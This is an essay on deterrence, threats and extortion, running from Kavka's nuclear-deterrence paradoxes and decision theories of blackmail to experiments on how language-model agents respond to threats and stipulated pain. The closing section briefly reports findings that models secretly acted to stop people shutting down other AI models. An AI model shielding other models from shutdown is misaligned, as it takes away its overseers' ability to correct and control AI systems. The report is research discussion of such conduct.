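Punishment is mostly unnecessary when people's convictions support a rule, and less effective when their convictions oppose it. The evidence for the first claim is much better. The church-tax trials assigned letters at random and recorded what people paid, and the most committed payers paid the same regardless of the threat in their letter. Evidence about opposing convictions comes largely from hypothetical deals and from conflicts in which governments chose when to act. This evidence shows that some people respond to pressure with anger, but not how many of them would hold out against a severe and believable threat.

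If a fine for late pickup leads a parent to stop treating punctuality as a courtesy, the day-care centre can usually solve the problem by raising the fine, because she does not object to being punctual. A heavier penalty may not work on someone who objects to the rule itself. It can confirm his belief that the authority is unjust, and if he sees obedience as betrayal, each increase gives him another chance to prove his loyalty.

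Punishment can also turn supporters or bystanders into opponents. In the first internment raids of August 1971, soldiers working from poor and outdated lists arrested 342 people from the Catholic community. Many had no current connection with the IRA, and the authorities soon released about a hundred of them. A man who had no moral objection to the law before the raid could easily have formed one by the time he got home.

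## Whether moral agents can make credible threats of their own

The targets in most of the examples so far could only comply or refuse. Many real targets can also threaten to retaliate, and someone who expects retaliation may leave them alone. Suppose a raider would gain 50 by attacking a village and lose 200 if the villagers hit back. He attacks unless he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 25 per cent. If he knows the villagers think revenge is wrong, he puts the chance near zero. He can then also demand tribute, because the villagers know he could safely attack if they refused.

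### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the hardest version of this problem, in which the only threat that would work is a threat to do something terrible. His main example is a nuclear power whose rival might attack or blackmail it. He calls such a case a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

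1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. That intention would very probably deter the offence.
3. Both harms are very large, and retaliation would do about as much harm as the offence, or less.
4. If the offence happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka expects few real cases to meet the first condition, because bluffing usually works well enough. But a government may be unable to bluff if spies or leaks would reveal that it doesn't mean to retaliate.

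Suppose a rival's attack on a country would kill 50 million people, and the country's retaliation would kill another 50 million. If the country doesn't intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. If it does intend to, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and the expected number of deaths, including those from retaliation, is 1 million. Forming the intention therefore saves 9 million lives on average. But if the rival attacks anyway, retaliating would kill another 50 million people without saving anyone.

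Kavka assumes that when a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as they run at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. It follows that the country's leader should form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle is plausible because intentions normally matter only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention is unusual because it affects what someone else does, and if it works, there is never an occasion to act on it.

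A good and rational leader can't simply decide to have this intention, though, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If those reasons don't move her, she isn't good, and if she accepts them but is disposed to retaliate anyway, she isn't rational. A vengeful leader who wants to punish attackers however much it harms others has no such difficulty. Kavka concludes that virtue can prevent someone from doing the right thing. This contradicts the Right-Good Principle, which holds that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.

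The good leader could hand the weapons to someone who wants revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If neither is available, Kavka's argument implies that she should try to become someone who would retaliate, perhaps through a programme of re-education. He compares her to a lazy student who enrols at a good college in the hope of picking up his classmates' habits. This conclusion contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, which forbids people from deliberately making themselves less virtuous. By the same argument, a leader who is already vengeful would be wrong to reform. Kavka finds these conclusions hard to accept, but admits he sees no entirely satisfactory way to avoid them.

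An impartial altruist would agree that she should form the intention to retaliate, but couldn't do so without changing her values. A constraint-keeping agent who refuses only to kill might be in the same position, since the intention would probably never lead her to kill anyone. If she also refuses to intend to kill, she rejects Kavka's claim that she should form the intention, as the philosopher Anthony Kenny did when he argued that nuclear deterrence is immoral. A country led by such a person has no deterrent of this kind, and its rivals may know that.

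### Gauthier's answer

The philosopher David Gauthier took a different view in the 1980s while discussing a parallel puzzle about rationality, as Kavka explains in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). Gauthier accepted that retaliating after a threat has failed does more harm than good, even by the agent's own values. But he argued that retaliating is rational if adopting the intention to retaliate was rational, because we have to assess an act together with the intention behind it. If he is right, a clear-headed agent can sincerely threaten to retaliate without corrupting herself.

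Gauthier argues that rational agents would achieve more if they were the kind who retaliate, since they would deter more attacks. Kavka replies by imagining an eccentric billionaire who gives a fortune to everyone with some irrational trait. It might be rational to try to acquire the trait, but that wouldn't make the trait itself rational. Gauthier also argues that a rational agent assesses whole plans instead of separate acts. Kavka answers that rational people change their plans when the stakes are high and they learn something important, as when a leader whose country has just been destroyed learns that her threat failed.

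Kavka's main objection is a thought experiment. Someone offers you a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very sick for a day, and they can tell what you really intend. You have a good reason to form the intention, but once you have been paid, you have no reason to drink. So it can be rational to form an intention and irrational to carry it out.

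A defender of Gauthier could reply that people who reason like this won't form the intention, while people who would drink the toxin get rich. But this shows only that being that kind of person is profitable, as having the billionaire's favourite trait was. The reply is even less convincing for nuclear threats, where carrying out the plan would kill 50 million people instead of making someone ill for a day. Gauthier eventually changed his mind. In a 1994 article quoted in Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996), he says that carrying out an apocalyptic threat would not be rational, even for someone who reasonably expected to benefit from making it.

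### Kroon and the use of anger

The philosopher Frederick Kroon agrees with Kavka that making the threat can be right and that carrying it out would be wrong and irrational. But he thinks a good and rational leader can still form the intention to carry out the threat, because she has emotions. When she imagines her country destroyed after everything she has done to prevent it, she becomes so angry that she imagines choosing revenge. She and her enemies both realise that she might really react this way, so she keeps her weapons and makes sure that no lengthy review would delay their use.

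On Kroon's account, the agent hasn't corrupted herself, because she still prefers not to retaliate if deterrence fails, and she won't if she remains rational after an attack. But an attacker would have to rely on her remaining rational at the worst moment of her life. Kroon compares her to a woman who knows that a certain kind of attack would make her psychotic and dangerous to her attackers. The woman could have the condition cured, but she rationally keeps it because it protects her.

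A critic could object that the leader doesn't intend to retaliate, and only expects that she might. Kroon answers that she would still be making a serious threat. The distinction matters little to a potential attacker. If he would gain 10 from attacking and lose 1,000 from retaliation, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent should deter him. Kavka discusses the similar idea that having nuclear weapons may be enough to deter an attack, whatever their owner intends. He is reluctant to rely on it because deterrence also has to work against reckless leaders, and one failure could be catastrophic.

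Kroon's solution depends on ordinary human anger, so it wouldn't help an altruist who felt none. It also works less well for threats made on someone else's behalf. Kroon accepts that people may feel vengeful when they imagine an attack on an ally but react more coolly to a real one. He thinks this was always a problem for the American threat to retaliate if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

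### Altruists who are reluctant to punish

Altruists can have the same trouble in everyday life, where punishing someone may only mean no longer helping them. Bernheim and Stark argued in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988) that altruism can leave every member of a family worse off. Altruists are easy to exploit and may be extremely reluctant to punish people who betray them. Bernheim and Stark write, in a passage quoted in Povey's *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (2010), that others may see an altruist as a "softy" and ignore his threats. They add that altruists may do undesirable things to discourage later exploitation. For example, a mother might tie up her savings so that her son can't count on her to pay his debts.

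Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, analyse this weakness with a repeated game in which two partners each cooperate or defect in every round. In one of their examples, each gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each partner threatens to defect in every later round if the other defects.

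Let w be the weight each partner gives to the other's payoff. If w is 0.5, a partner values an outcome at her own payoff plus half of the other's.

| w | Both cooperate | She defects, partner cooperates | Both defect | She cooperates, partner defects | Is she tempted to defect? | Will she punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 10 | 2.4 | 2 | yes | yes |
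| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 5 | yes | no |
| 0.8 | 10.8 | 10 | 3.6 | 8 | no | no |

When w is 0.5, a partner who has been betrayed would get 3 by defecting in return and 5 by continuing to cooperate, so her threat to defect isn't credible. But each partner would still get 10 by defecting while the other cooperates, and only 9 if both cooperate. This threat fails to sustain cooperation whenever w is between 1/4 and 2/3.

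A little altruism helps, because it makes defecting less tempting. Selfish partners cooperate only if they value each round at least 50 per cent as much as the one before, but partners with a w of 0.2 need only 37 per cent. Two very altruistic partners also do well together, since neither wants to defect. But a selfish partner could defect against a very altruistic one in every round and collect 10 each time.

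The breakdown at intermediate weights depends partly on the choice of threat. Suppose the partners agreed that anyone who defected would make amends by cooperating while the other defected. With a w of 0.5, the culprit would then get 5 a round instead of 9, and the injured partner would gladly impose this penalty because she would get 10. An altruist may also punish to change someone's behaviour. At the same weight, she loses 2 in one round by defecting against a selfish partner, but if this persuades him to cooperate, she gains 4 in every later round. She lacks this reason to punish when punishment will change nothing, as in Kavka's nuclear case.

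Alger and Weibull also study moralists, who give some weight to what they would get if their partner acted as they do. In this game, a moralist won't punish if that weight is above 1/3 and is tempted to defect if it is below 1/2. Moralists between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore have the same problem as the altruists. Alger and Weibull state that moralists of any degree can keep cooperating in games of this kind, but their formulas imply this exception.

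### Punishing people because they deserve it

Some people punish wrongdoers without expecting any benefit. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) describes a one-round experiment, in which punishing someone could not improve his later behaviour. Punishing also cost the punisher as much as the person punished, so it couldn't narrow the gap between them. Even so, 60 per cent of those who cooperated punished people who didn't. In another experiment, participants punished those who contributed little to a common fund, although the experimenters would reveal the punishments only after the game.

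Altruism can weaken the motive to punish. In Hwang and Bowles's model, members of a group dislike people who contribute too little to a shared project, but they also care about everyone's welfare. If the strength of their dislike is 0.8 and they have no altruism, they punish anyone who contributes less than half the maximum. If their altruism rises to 0.4, they punish only those who contribute less than a quarter, so members can contribute less without being punished. In an experiment, more altruistic American students spent slightly less on punishment. An increase of one standard deviation in altruism reduced their spending by 0.13 standard deviations.

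The economist Robert Frank explained in *Passions within Reason* (1988) how a desire to punish can benefit the person who has it. In one of his examples, a thief considers stealing a briefcase worth $200. The owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court for a day, so a purely self-interested owner wouldn't press charges, and a thief who knew this would steal the briefcase. An owner who is outraged by injustice would go to court even at a loss of $300. If the thief knows this, he leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner never has to give up the day's earnings.

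Frank regards emotions such as anger as commitments because they lead people to do things that self-interest would rule out at the time. These emotions deter only if other people can recognise them, and Frank argues that strong emotions show in the face and voice in ways that are difficult to fake. If a thief misjudges the owner of a $200 briefcase and steals it, the owner's sense of justice leads him to recover it at a cost of $300.

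### Whom the retaliation would hurt

The outraged owner wants to punish only the thief. His sense of justice would make him less willing to retaliate if it also meant hurting the thief's children. A leader who wants revenge and doesn't care about foreigners has no such reluctance. Kavka points out that killing innocent foreigners for revenge would still be immoral, though not irrational for someone with those aims. The table applies these differences to a single attack, after which retaliation could not prevent further harm.

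| Agent | Retaliates if only the attacker would suffer? | Retaliates if innocent outsiders would suffer too? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | no | no |
| Group-motivated, and angry about harm to the group | yes | yes |
| Impartial altruist | no | no |
| Constraint-keeping, and believes wrongdoers deserve punishment | yes | no |

Impartial concern for everyone's welfare weakens an agent's threats to retaliate the most, because an altruist counts the attacker's suffering as a loss too. Loyalty, anger and the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer all strengthen such threats. An agent who won't harm the innocent can still threaten the guilty, so she can be dangerous to attack if she also believes in punishment. Self-interested agents and altruists may also have reason to retaliate if doing so would prevent later attacks.

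A leader who keeps to moral constraints could try to deter a nuclear attack by threatening only military bases and factories far from cities. Kavka calls this policy Scrupulous Retaliation, and doubts it would deter as reliably as a threat against everyone. An enemy who believed she would keep to it could also move his most valuable bases and factories into cities, where she would refuse to bomb them.

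## Refusing threats as a policy

A leader who can't bring herself to punish people for threatening her may still be safe if nobody expects her to give in, because they would then have nothing to gain from a threat. The four types of agent differ in what they value, but two people with the same values can also respond differently to the same threat if one decides what to do when it arrives and the other follows the policy she would have chosen beforehand.

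### When a threat is worth making

Suppose a threatener gains G if the target yields. If she refuses, he carries out the threat at a cost of k to himself, because he has committed himself to doing so. If she yields with probability r, the threat is worth making when

r × G > (1 − r) × k

The left side is his expected gain and the right side his expected loss. The two are equal when

r = k / (G + k)

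If G is 30 and k is 10, this break-even probability is 10/40, or 0.25. He threatens targets who yield more than a quarter of the time and leaves firmer ones alone. The condition doesn't include the harm to the target, so a threat of ten times the harm helps him only if it makes her more likely to yield.

A bluffer loses nothing if the target refuses, so any chance that she will yield makes his threat worthwhile. But she also loses nothing by refusing, because he won't carry out the threat.

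*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, by Tobias Baumann, judges threats by three ratios. In his example, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press his button in response, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000.

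| Ratio | Alice's threat | With Bob's counterthreat | Extortion works well only if the ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain to the cost of carrying out the threat | 2 | 0.4 | above 1 |
| Target's loss from yielding to the further loss from refusing | 0.11 | 0.1 | below 1 |
| Harm to the target to the cost to the threatener | 20 | 4.4 | above 1 |

Baumann expects extortion to fail if even one of the ratios is unfavourable to the threatener. The ratio of gain to cost, G/k, also determines the break-even probability. Alice's threat is worth making if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Bob will yield, but his counterthreat raises that threshold to 71 per cent.

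The ratio of harm to cost is meant to capture credibility. If Alice's button destroyed all her own money as well as Bob's, the ratio would be 1 and Bob would probably not believe her. When the demand is for money, however, the ratio adds nothing, because any threat that passes the other two tests has a harm-to-cost ratio above 2. The ratio can rule out a threat by itself only when the threatener would gain more than twice what the target would lose by complying, as might happen if the demand were for a password.

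Other people's reactions change the figures too. A gangster may gain respect by carrying out a threat, which lowers k, while a merchant might lose customers, which raises it. If paying $10,000 attracts other extortionists, the target loses more than $10,000. She can also deliberately make yielding worse for herself by vowing in public never to do it, as governments do when they announce that they won't pay ransoms.

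### Yielding just rarely enough

A target who always refuses suffers the full harm whenever someone threatens her anyway. One proposal is that she yield at random, with a probability just below the point at which the threatener would break even. The threatener then still expects to lose by making the threat, but the target sometimes escapes the harm.

Suppose the target loses 30 if she yields and 200 if the threat is carried out. The threatener gains 30 (G) if she yields and loses 10 (k) if he has to carry out the threat. If she yields 24 per cent of the time, his expected gain is 7.2 and his expected loss is 7.6, so he does better to leave her alone. If he threatens her anyway, she loses 159 on average, compared with 200 if she never yielded.

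The improvement is much larger when carrying out the threat would also be a disaster for the threatener. If k is 970, the break-even probability is 97 per cent. She can then yield 96 per cent of the time, which cuts her average loss to 37. He would still lose more than he gains, on average, by threatening her.

The rule also makes greedy demands less likely to succeed. If the threatener demands something worth 90 to him and k is still 10, the break-even probability falls to 10 per cent, so she has to yield less often.

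To use the rule, the target must know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If she thinks k is 10 when it is 5, the break-even probability is 14 per cent, and her policy of yielding 24 per cent of the time makes threatening her profitable. The threatener may also be able to repeat a threat after she refuses, instead of carrying it out. With three attempts, the chance that she yields at least once is 56 per cent. She also has to accept the result of the draw, even though someone who has just drawn "refuse" and is about to lose everything has a strong reason to draw again.

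### Deciding before the threat or after it

Causal decision theory is the most popular formal account of rational choice. It tells an agent to choose the act with the best consequences, holding fixed whatever the act can't affect. Once a threat has been made, the agent can't undo it, so the agent compares the consequences of yielding with those of refusing, as in the yielding condition.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a different procedure in *Functional Decision Theory*. A functional agent considers what would happen if her way of making decisions led to each choice, including the effects on anyone who has predicted that choice. They compare the two procedures in a case they call mechanical blackmail.

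A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1 million if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to be exposed, so she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

A causal agent who receives the blackmail letter pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million. The blackmailer sent the letter because she predicted that the agent would pay. A functional agent refuses, because she reasons that being someone who pays would get her a letter and lose her $1,000, while the blackmailer would never send a letter to someone who refuses.

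If the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, the functional agent may still receive a letter. Whether she pays depends on how often the blackmailer makes this mistake.

| Chance of wrongly blackmailing a refuser | Expected loss for someone who pays | Expected loss for someone who refuses | Functional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | refuses |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | refuses |
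| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | pays |

If the error rate is 0.09 per cent, she refuses even after receiving the letter, and loses $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this loss because people who refuse lose less on average.

Choosing at random whether to pay would work far better here than always refusing. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1 million if she doesn't, so the blackmail breaks even if she pays about 99.9 per cent of the time. If she paid 99.8 per cent of the time, it would be unprofitable. If a blackmailer mistakenly threatened her, she would lose about $3,000 on average, instead of the $1 million she would lose by always refusing.

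Several related theories also recommend refusing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent picks the best policy for every situation she might face, before taking account of what she has observed, and then follows it. In a similar blackmail case, she acts as if she can't tell whether she is really being blackmailed or only part of the blackmailer's prediction. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a less exotic idea, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it, even when she would choose differently if starting afresh. To refuse on this basis, she must already have planned to, whereas a functional agent refuses even if she had never thought about blackmail before the letter came.

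A causal agent can see that agents who refuse threats do better. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay to bind herself in advance, and Soares and Fallenstein add that she would design another agent to refuse this kind of blackmail. The theories therefore disagree only when the threat arrives before she has bound herself. David Gauthier made the same kind of argument about nuclear retaliation, but he applied it to carrying out threats rather than refusing them.

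Under evidential decision theory, another rival, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. This lets others extort money from her without making a threat. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a woman has heard a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay.

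An evidential agent pays because, if she gets the letter and pays, her house must be sound. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If one house in a hundred has them, she gets a letter 99 per cent of the time and loses an average of $990. Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay.

### Values or procedure?

A selfish agent with a policy of refusing threats can be harder to coerce than an altruist who decides afresh each time. Suppose either would lose 30 by yielding. The threatener can do 100 worth of harm to the selfish agent, or 100 to each of fifty strangers whom the altruist cares about. He always threatens people he knows will yield. He threatens people who would refuse only 5 per cent of the time, by mistake, and then carries out the threat. At each opportunity, the altruist yields and loses 30, while the selfish agent loses 5 on average.

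| Agent | Decides once threatened | Chooses a policy in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | yields: 100 is more than 30 | refuses: 5% of 100 is 5 |
| Impartial altruist | yields: 5,000 is more than 30 | yields: 5% of 5,000 is 250 |

The selfish agent resists only if she chooses a policy in advance, so how an agent decides can matter as much as what she values. The altruist yields even when she chooses a policy in advance, because she has so much to lose from a mistake that refusing makes sense only if mistakes happen less than 0.6 per cent of the time. The selfish agent refuses as long as they happen less than 30 per cent of the time. An agent's values determine which threats can hurt her and how much she risks by refusing, and her decision procedure determines whether she takes into account that her refusal may prevent the threat.

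Values can also produce refusal directly, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. He writes that an agent who follows causal decision theory and has a strong enough sense of pride would rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than submit. In mechanical blackmail, a target who counted the humiliation of paying as a loss of more than $999,000 would refuse without thinking about policies. Blackmailers who knew this would leave him alone, as Robert Frank's thief leaves the outraged owner's briefcase alone. If Schwarz were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would give it causal decision theory and concern for other people.

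If a blackmailer knows that a target will refuse, it doesn't matter to him whether the reason is pride, principle or policy, unless he wants to change the target's mind. If he becomes known for wrongly predicting who will refuse, the functional agent will start paying. The proud man will still refuse to pay, and a constraint-keeping agent will still refuse to commit murder, however often the blackmailer is wrong.

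### When refusal doesn't prevent the threat

Schwarz's main objection concerns someone already facing blackmail. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain you will never face a similar threat again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but not perfect. A functional agent would refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

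He admits he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept. He also grants that functional agents may do better over a lifetime, because blackmailers tend to avoid them. But among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do much better. He adds that someone might reward causal agents and punish functional ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would be unfair, since it punishes people for how they decide instead of what they do. They claim an advantage for functional agents only in fair problems, and concede they have no precise definition of a fair problem.

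Schwarz also thinks the theory is incomplete. A functional agent has to imagine her decision procedure giving an answer it doesn't give, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as imagining that a mathematical truth is false. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so she needs some other way to work out what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge they lack a general method for doing this. For simple blackmail she may not need one, because she can compare how blackmailers treat people who pay and people who refuse.

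The comparison favours refusing only if the threatener can tell the two kinds of people apart. He can do this by reputation, which *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses as a comparison for predicting another agent's decisions. But a mugger who meets a stranger at night doesn't know her reputation, so he has to rely on what people usually do. If G is 30, k is 10 and 40 per cent of people yield, he threatens everyone. A woman who refuses then suffers the harm without preventing any threats, and a functional agent would yield too, unless she thought many others were deciding in the same way. Fifteen people in every hundred would have to switch from yielding to refusing to bring the rate down to the break-even 25 per cent.

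The threatener may also be the first to commit himself. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other has to swerve or crash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. He explains that such agents have a strong reason to commit themselves early, before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other.

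Commitments to be fair can lead to conflict, just as two drivers playing chicken will crash if they both throw away their steering wheels at the same moment. Suppose two sides are dividing 100, and each has sworn to fight anyone who demands more than a fair share. If one believes its fair share is 60 and the other believes its own is 55, each will consider the other a bully, and they will fight over a difference of 15. Kokotajlo worries that advanced AI systems could do this, because they might make binding commitments much more easily than people can. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but couldn't commit herself to doing it.

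A target with a policy of refusal doesn't clearly win such a contest. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can predict each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target will refuse and leave her alone, or the target might foresee that the threatener will carry out the threat whatever she does, and yield. Baumann finds both outcomes plausible. He also reports an argument that being worse at prediction can be an advantage. A target who can't predict the threatener can still decide never to yield, and a threatener who can predict her has to take that decision into account.

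Refusal doesn't deter some threateners. If a man would enjoy hurting the target, k is negative, and the threat is worth making even if he is certain that she will refuse. A functional agent therefore weighs this threat as a causal agent would. Paying him may not help, since he may hurt her anyway. A calculating threatener might pretend to be this kind of man, or try to become one, because functional agents would then have less reason to refuse. A target who knows this has to estimate how many of the men who seem unstoppable became that way because they expected to gain from it.

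### Telling a threat from an offer

To refuse threats as a policy, an agent has to tell them apart from offers. If she refused every conditional demand, she would never be worth threatening, but she could never buy anything either, because a shopkeeper who says "no money, no bread" is also making a conditional demand. Baumann points out that extortion and trade can have the same payoffs, because in both cases two parties agree on a price that leaves each better off than if the deal fails.

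In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing each with the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been in that course of events, while an offer makes the consequences of accepting better. A shopkeeper selling bread makes an offer because the customer would otherwise have none, and a mugger makes a threat because his victim would otherwise have walked home safely.

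"Expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day says he won't if the slave does him a service. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual beating, but a threat if the baseline is how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick suggests using the baseline that the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so by this test he faces a threat.

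*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asks why the baseline should matter once someone has made the demand, since by then the normal course of events is no longer available. Its author suspects that "blackmail" isn't a feature of the situation, but a word we use when our minds tell us not to cooperate. If so, advice to refuse blackmail leaves the hardest part, deciding what counts as blackmail, to intuition. One reader's example is a man who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if you pay him $1,000. He leaves the child no worse off than if he had stayed at home, but most people would call it blackmail because he ought to save the child anyway. The same reader mentions firefighters' strikes, in which the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public because they disagree about what the firefighters ought to do without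 a deal.

A more practical test from the discussion is to ask what the other person would do if he thought you couldn't respond to incentives. Suppose your neighbour's trees block your view, and he offers to cut them down for £500. If he planted them because he likes trees, he would have planted them anyway, so refusing to pay leaves you without a view. If he planted them to charge you, he wouldn't have bothered if he had known that you never pay. A policy of refusing is useful only against the second neighbour, since, as one reader put it, you want a trader to choose you and a threatener to choose someone else.

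This test checks whether refusing would have prevented the demand, which is what an agent choosing a policy needs to know. But the result depends on the other person's motives, which he can disguise. The neighbour who wants your money will say that he loves trees. The reader who proposed the test saw a worse problem. It gives people a reason to become spiteful, because if they really would do the harm anyway, their threats would pass as offers.

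The test also classes many legal penalties with extortion, since courts impose them partly to influence behaviour. But defying the courts as a policy would be foolish. A court has reason to fine even an offender who will never change, because other people are watching, so k may be negative in her case too. Baumann thinks people accept such penalties because most people benefit from living under them, whereas extortion leaves most people worse off.

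A threat can take the form of a promise to reward someone else. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a scheme in which an extortionist tells one player to pay a fee, or he will reward another player for doing something that hurts the first. Suppose you and a rival both run bakeries that charge high prices. Your rival earns 50 a week, and would earn 45 if she cut her prices, which would cost you 40. The extortionist demands 30 from you and promises that, if you refuse, he will pay her 10 to cut her prices. She would then earn 55 by cutting them, so you do better to pay the 30 than to lose 40.

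Ramírez and colleagues call this non-coercive because it involves a reward and no punishment. By Nozick's test it is a threat, because refusing leaves you worse off than if the extortionist had never appeared. He also has no reason to pay your rival once you have refused, so the scheme works only if he has committed himself to doing so. He gains 30 if you pay and loses 10 if you don't, so the scheme is worth trying if he thinks you are more than 25 per cent likely to pay.

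## How language-model agents respond to threats

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of human writing to produce text. Given a task and tools such as email, it can act as an agent, and other agents can then threaten it. Researchers have to infer its motives from what it writes and does, which is harder than with people because its training text is full of characters who bargain, beg or hit back when threatened. A model that gives in may be reproducing that pattern without giving weight to the threatened harm. The experiments below therefore show how particular models responded to threats, but don't establish that any of them has one of the four kinds of motive.

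While preparing an experiment, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, 2026). One example is a person who demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread if refused. They suspect that people in the training text seldom make threats their targets don't care about, so a model predicts that the target has some reason to pay. A model's giving in to a threat is therefore not reliable evidence that it cares about the threatened outcome.

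Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that models have also acted to stop people from shutting down other models. The researchers who found this don't know why the models did it.

### Penalties aimed at the model

The simplest test of self-interest is to attach a penalty to a tempting choice, as in Becker's model. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models played a game for points in which the highest-scoring option carried a pain penalty. The researchers varied the intensity of the pain, which was only stipulated.

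Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ switched most of their answers to the less painful options once the penalty passed a threshold. But when the scale used words instead of numbers, Command R+ went back to maximising points at "excruciating pain", which a self-interested agent should have tried hardest to avoid. For GPT-4o, each extra unit of pain multiplied the odds of choosing the highest-scoring option by 0.47. If those odds were 10 to 1 at one level of pain, they would be roughly 1 to 4 at a level five units higher. The choices of Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 showed no relationship to the pain.

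In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared the internal activity of 25 models as they processed sentences about pain and sentences about related things, such as fear or bad news. They found a pattern specific to pain in every model. This pattern responded when a conversation directed harm at the model but not when the user was suffering, whereas the patterns for fear and negative emotion did the reverse. This suggests that models represent harm to themselves differently from harm to others, which an agent would need to do to weigh the two differently.

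But a model can represent a harm without trying to avoid it. When Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened the pain pattern in some Qwen models, those models often pressed buttons that they had been told would delete a user's photos, another model or themselves, even when pressing gained them nothing. The researchers conclude that the pattern disrupts the avoidance of harm more than it motivates an escape from pain. They did not study threats, so their results don't show whether a threat would produce the same state.

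Many users believe that threats make models work better, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. Five models answered each question 25 times under each of nine prompts. The prompts included a plain baseline, threats to punch the model, report it to HR, kick a puppy or replace the model if it ever answered wrongly, and promises of a thousand-dollar or trillion-dollar tip.

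None of the threats or rewards had a meaningful overall effect. Of the 40 comparisons with the baseline on each set of questions, 5 were statistically significant for science and 10 for engineering. Chance would produce about two in each set, so some prompts probably did affect scores, but mostly by distracting the models. The shutdown threat was an email, and the Gemini models sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question. One prompt, about a mother who needed cancer treatment, raised one model's engineering score by almost 10 percentage points.

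Scores on individual questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues treat these swings as real but unpredictable. Some were probably noise, because thousands of comparisons with only 25 attempts per question would produce a few very large differences by chance.

These results are weak evidence about motives. A threat can improve a target's work only if the target could do better by trying harder. If a model doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question, trying harder won't help, so p and q are almost equal and even a credible threat gives it no reason to change. The threats weren't credible either, since nobody can carry out a threat to punch a program. The tests also used fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and newer ones might respond differently.

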